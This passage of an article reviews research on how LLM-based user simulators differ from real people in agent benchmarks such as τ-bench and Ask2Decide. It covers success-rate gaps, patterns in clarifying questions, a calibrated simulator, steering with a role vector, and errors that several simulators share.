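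People were also less patient. They used accusing language more often than any of the simulators, and they changed their approach in only 8.4% of their messages, compared with 19.1% for GPT-4o. These rates cover all messages, not only those that followed a mistake by the agent, so they only roughly indicate how people and simulators react to mistakes. The researchers also used GPT-5 to screen out sessions in which a participant had played the role badly, which may have removed some of the least cooperative customers.

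Instructing the simulator to act more like a person didn't solve the problem. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

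### How people rated the questions

After each conversation, the participants said whether the agent had asked too few clarifying questions, too many or about the right number. They also rated the effort of answering as low, medium or high. Testers need ratings like these to base the penalty for a question on evidence.

Participants' ratings were nearly the same whether τ-bench had scored the conversation as a success or a failure. A success rate is therefore almost useless for judging how burdensome the questions were. Participants also thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures.

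The ratings can't be used directly in the cost rule, because "medium" effort has no fixed value in seconds or points. In addition, the participants were crowd workers playing a part. Someone whose own air purifier is broken may be less patient with a fourth question, or more willing to answer it because the result matters to them.

Asking simulated users how they felt would be a poor substitute for asking people. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than people did on most aspects of the experience, and its overall score was higher by 18% of the scale.

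### Do simulators make agents look better?

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, the agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with human customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, completing up to 77.8%, and the researchers conclude that simulators create an "easy mode". The agent did worse with four models trained to imitate people than with human customers, which the researchers attribute to the models' difficulty in following the customers' instructions.

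In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found errors in both directions. They ran τ-bench's retail tasks five times each with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose 18 tasks, three for each possible success rate from 0% to 100%. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria completed four tasks each with the same agent. Most groups had about 40 participants.

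Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulators understate success on the hardest tasks and overstate it on moderately difficult ones. The agent's success rates with the simulator differed from its rates with American participants by an average of 15.1 percentage points. It succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with the simulator, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of the simulated runs.

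The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Across the 18 tasks, the average success rate was 50.0% with the simulator and 45.2% with American participants, so the simulator overestimated success overall here too. The result on the hardest tasks comes partly from how the researchers grouped them. A simulated success rate of 0% can't be too high, so any success with people makes it look too low.

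Five runs are also few enough for luck to matter. A task that the agent would pass 20% of the time with the simulator has a 33% chance of failing all five runs (0.8⁵). Likewise, a task that scored 100% may have a lower true pass rate. The gap on the 60% tasks can't be explained by scores being at the 0% or 100% limit, but there were only three of these tasks.

The studies also used different agents and different sets of tasks, so the sizes of their gaps aren't directly comparable.

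The simulator represented some groups of people much better than others. The second column below can be compared with the simulator's average success rate of 50.0%.

| Participants | Agent's success with people | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, aged 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
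| US, African American Vernacular English, aged 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, aged 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference between the two American dialect groups was statistically significant, but the differences between countries were not. The oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers had only 22 participants. For speakers of Standard American English, the simulator was wrong by 11.7 points on a typical group of tasks. Its errors on hard and easy tasks cancelled out, so its average was almost exactly right, and a tester who checked only the average would have missed them.

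Changing the simulator can also change the score. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

### From task success to clarification

Neither study labelled which of the agent's questions were necessary, so any bias in clarification scores must be inferred from these results. The causes of failure give some reason to expect bias. Seshadri and colleagues reviewed 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator. The customer alone was at fault in 62.2% of the human conversations and 40.0% of the simulated ones. People misunderstood their instructions or carried out only part of them.

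An agent that checks a detail before changing an order could catch some of a user's mistakes. If a simulated user makes fewer mistakes than a real one, the same check will more often seem unnecessary. The simulator may therefore favour agents that ask fewer questions, even while it raises success rates overall.

In the study, the agent asked a question in 56.3% of its messages to people and 51.8% of its messages to simulated customers, a small difference. These figures are the study's closest measure of clarifying questions, but they count questions of every kind, such as whether the customer needs anything else.

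### Planning tasks with decoy facts

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, measured clarification more directly. In their 43 planning tasks, called Ask2Decide, a human or simulated operator has notes with facts that the agent's records lack. The operator answers only questions about a specific object, so asking "Any other constraints?" yields no useful information. The agent submits a plan and can revise it up to twice if the operator rejects it.

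A program called a solver works out which facts are worth asking about. It gives each plan a loss, which is 1 if the plan can't be carried out and otherwise the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, up to 1. The regret of not knowing a fact h is

regret(h) = min over plans x of max(loss of x if h is false, loss of x if h is true)

The regret is the loss from the safest plan an agent could choose without knowing whether the fact is true. If one plan is best either way, the regret is zero and the agent doesn't need to ask.

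In a task about scheduling rides for two vehicles, the records list 11:40 as the time vehicle 1 must be back, but today it must be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which doesn't change the best plan, though it sounds just as important. The test contains 95 decoys like this, and an agent that asks about everything will uncover them along with the facts that matter.

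A fact can also affect the outcome without being worth asking about. In a task about blending sweets, using today's price of glucose syrup instead of the old one lowers the profit, but it doesn't change the best blend once the agent knows the other facts.

The table shows results with a simulated operator that the researchers calibrated to people. The last two columns give the share of facts the agent learned before its first plan.

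| Model | Questions per task | First-plan loss | Loss when told everything | Final-plan loss | Facts that mattered | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 3% | 0% |

GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly when it had all the facts, so nearly all of the loss on its first plans came from missing information. Asking more questions didn't necessarily help. On 17 of the larger tasks, it asked 11.2 questions on average but learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the decoys.

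The final plans are a misleading measure of how well an agent asks questions. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, yet its loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after the operator rejected its plans. The main score therefore uses the first plan, which the agent makes before receiving any corrections.

### What people revealed before and after a wrong plan

Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. They weren't experts in scheduling or logistics, so they received the notes, a check of each plan against the true conditions, and optional hints about which note a question was about.

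When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies rejected it or hinted at the problem without giving the fact that would correct it. An ordinary simulator, a language model with the notes and the rules in its prompt, left out that fact in only 7% of its replies to wrong plans. The next table shows how often the agent's plans couldn't be carried out.

| Plan | With the ordinary simulator | With people |
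|---|---|---|
| First plan, when the agent had to ask | 48.5% | 32.9% |
| Final plan, when the agent had to ask | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| First plan, when the agent was told everything | 3.0% | 6.3% |

By this measure, the agent's asking looked worse with the ordinary simulator than with people. People revealed slightly more notes per reply (1.36, compared with 1.24), and they may have been less strict about refusing broad questions. The simulator was more generous than people only after the agent had made a mistake. The difference in final plans is about one session, so it could easily be due to chance. The difference in first plans is larger but still uncertain, because there were so few participants.

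The direction of the bias can depend on when a test scores the agent. A simulator may give less information than people would while the agent is asking questions, and more help than they would once it has guessed wrong. In tests that allow corrections, such as Dutta and colleagues', these differences would add to the advantage of guessing first.

### How reply reliability changes the value of asking

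Under the cost rule, asking is worthwhile when q(1 − p)L > c, where q is the chance that the reply resolves the uncertainty. Some tests set q to 1. For example, the simulated user in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* returns the exact text that the testers deleted, whatever the agent asks.

In Ask2Decide, the ordinary simulator gave the correcting fact in 93% of its replies to wrong plans, and people did so in 57% of theirs. To illustrate the effect of less reliable replies, suppose these were the chances that a reply to a question would help, and that the agent's guess is right half the time (p = 0.5).

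| Chance that the reply helps | Asking is worthwhile when a wrong guess costs more than |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 times a question |
| 93% | 2.2 times a question |
| 57% | 3.5 times a question |

If a wrong guess is three times as bad as a question, a test with the 93% user would favour asking, while one with the 57% user would favour guessing. This is only an illustration, because both percentages describe replies to wrong plans, and people may be much more forthcoming when an agent asks them a direct question.

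### Calibrating a simulator to people

Tang, Fan and colleagues used the human sessions to build a more realistic operator, CalOp. It produces each reply in three steps:

1. A program picks the type of reply at random, using the rates at which participants accepted plans, rejected them, gave hints or supplied corrections. It also sets a target length and a limit on the number of facts.
2. A language model selects the notes that the agent's message asks about. If the agent has named an object whose details have changed, the reply must include the change.
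3. The model writes the reply at the target length, using real replies from other tasks as examples of style.

Each simulator's score is its average relative difference from the human value across 11 measures, such as length and the number of notes revealed, so 0 would be a perfect match. CalOp scored 0.213 and the ordinary simulator 0.395. More than a third of this improvement came from one measure, how often the operator withheld the correcting fact after a wrong plan. CalOp withheld it in 48% of replies, close to the human 43%.

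Some of the match between CalOp and people is built in, because CalOp takes its rates from nine of the 19 participants and the comparison includes those nine people's replies. The added realism also reduced accuracy slightly, with 1.1% of CalOp's answers to direct questions wrong or invented, compared with none of the ordinary simulator's.

CalOp's replies matched people's more closely than the ordinary simulator's did, but the resulting scores weren't clearly closer. The average final-plan loss was 0.117 with people, 0.100 with CalOp and 0.085 with the ordinary simulator, and the margins of error overlapped. This validation didn't compare first plans, which the benchmark's main score depends on.

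In a separate run on 24 tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's first plan was unworkable on 16 tasks with CalOp and 14 with the ordinary simulator. Such failures had been less common with people than with the ordinary simulator, so CalOp may have moved this score further from the human result. But the difference is only two tasks, and the setup had changed since the human sessions. Testers who calibrate a simulator for clarification should check whether it matches people on the score they intend to report, as well as in the style of its replies.

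### The assistant behind the simulated user

Language models may make unusual users because developers train them to be assistants. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for this tendency in a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. They had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on 720 real conversations, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. They then calculated

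v = average of (activations as the user − activations as the assistant)

Both reflections concern the same conversation, so the subtraction should remove the topic and leave the difference between the roles. Steering adds a multiple of v to the model's activations as it writes, which pushes it towards the user's role. Steered requests were shorter and more casual, and steering raised the score for resemblance to a real user's message from 1.51 to 3.76 on a scale from 1 to 5.

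The effect on longer conversations was more mixed. The table compares how often certain behaviours appeared in messages from real students working with a maths tutor and from simulated students.

| Behaviour | Real students | Simulator | Simulator with strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a clarifying question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |
| Misunderstanding something | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
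| Expressing doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| Making a mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |

The unsteered simulator asked questions twice as often as real students but rarely misunderstood anything. Steering brought misunderstandings close to the human rate, but it made doubt and mistakes far too common and hardly changed the number of questions. It also weakened the traits that the researchers had given each simulated student. A simulator that seldom misunderstands is a problem for tests of clarifying questions, because real users can misread a question and answer a different one.

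Simulated users also tend to stay too long. Jeong and colleagues took 735 real conversations that users had abandoned and had models predict after each turn whether the user would leave. The unsteered Qwen model predicted that the user would leave in 48% of the conversations, and GPT 5.4 did so in only 26%. The strongest steering raised Qwen's figure to 67%, but the steered model often predicted that users would leave in the first few turns, long before they did.

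If a simulated user never gives up, an agent can ask a sixth or seventh question without risking its success rate, but a real user might leave, and the agent would fail the task. Jeong and colleagues didn't test whether clarifying questions drive people away. Most of their results come from one small model and from judge models.

Simulated users may also have knowledge that real users lack. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) describes earlier work in which simulated participants answered questions more accurately than people did, and simulated students and searchers had trouble acting as if they lacked knowledge. Ambig-SWE's simulated user could have the same problem because it has information about which files need changing.

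### Errors that several simulators share

Running several simulators and checking whether they agree can't reveal a bias they all share. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) compared real survey results with the answers of six language models that simulated people from 12 countries answering 60 opinion questions. All six models shared 58% of the variation in their errors.

Comparisons between countries were somewhat more accurate, with an average error of 16.6 percentage points, compared with 19.9 for single countries. About 65% of the shared error was the same for every country, so it disappeared when Zerhoudi subtracted one country's result from another's. Disagreement between the simulators was also a better warning of error for these comparisons. It was higher for an invalid estimate than for a valid one 87% of the time, compared with 71% for single countries.

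Correcting the simulators' estimates with human data helped more. Zerhoudi measured the simulators' average error on each question in seven countries and subtracted it from their estimates for the other five. This reduced the average error in those five from 19.4 to 12.9 points. A tester could similarly have people answer the agent's questions on some tasks and use the results to correct the scores on others.

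These were single survey answers, not conversations, and Zerhoudi says that applying the findings to interactive tasks needs separate evidence. But the idea of a cancelling error matters for rankings. If a simulator adds ten points to every model's score, the ranking is still right even though the scores are wrong. If it gives fuller answers to broad questions than people do, it helps the models that ask such questions, which can change the ranking.

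None of the studies with human users can show whether simulators rank models in the wrong order, because each had people talk to only one agent. Participants talked to GPT-5.2 in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, GPT-4o in the study by Seshadri and colleagues, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Ask2Decide. To test this, researchers would need to have people answer questions from at least two models that ask in different ways, on the same tasks.
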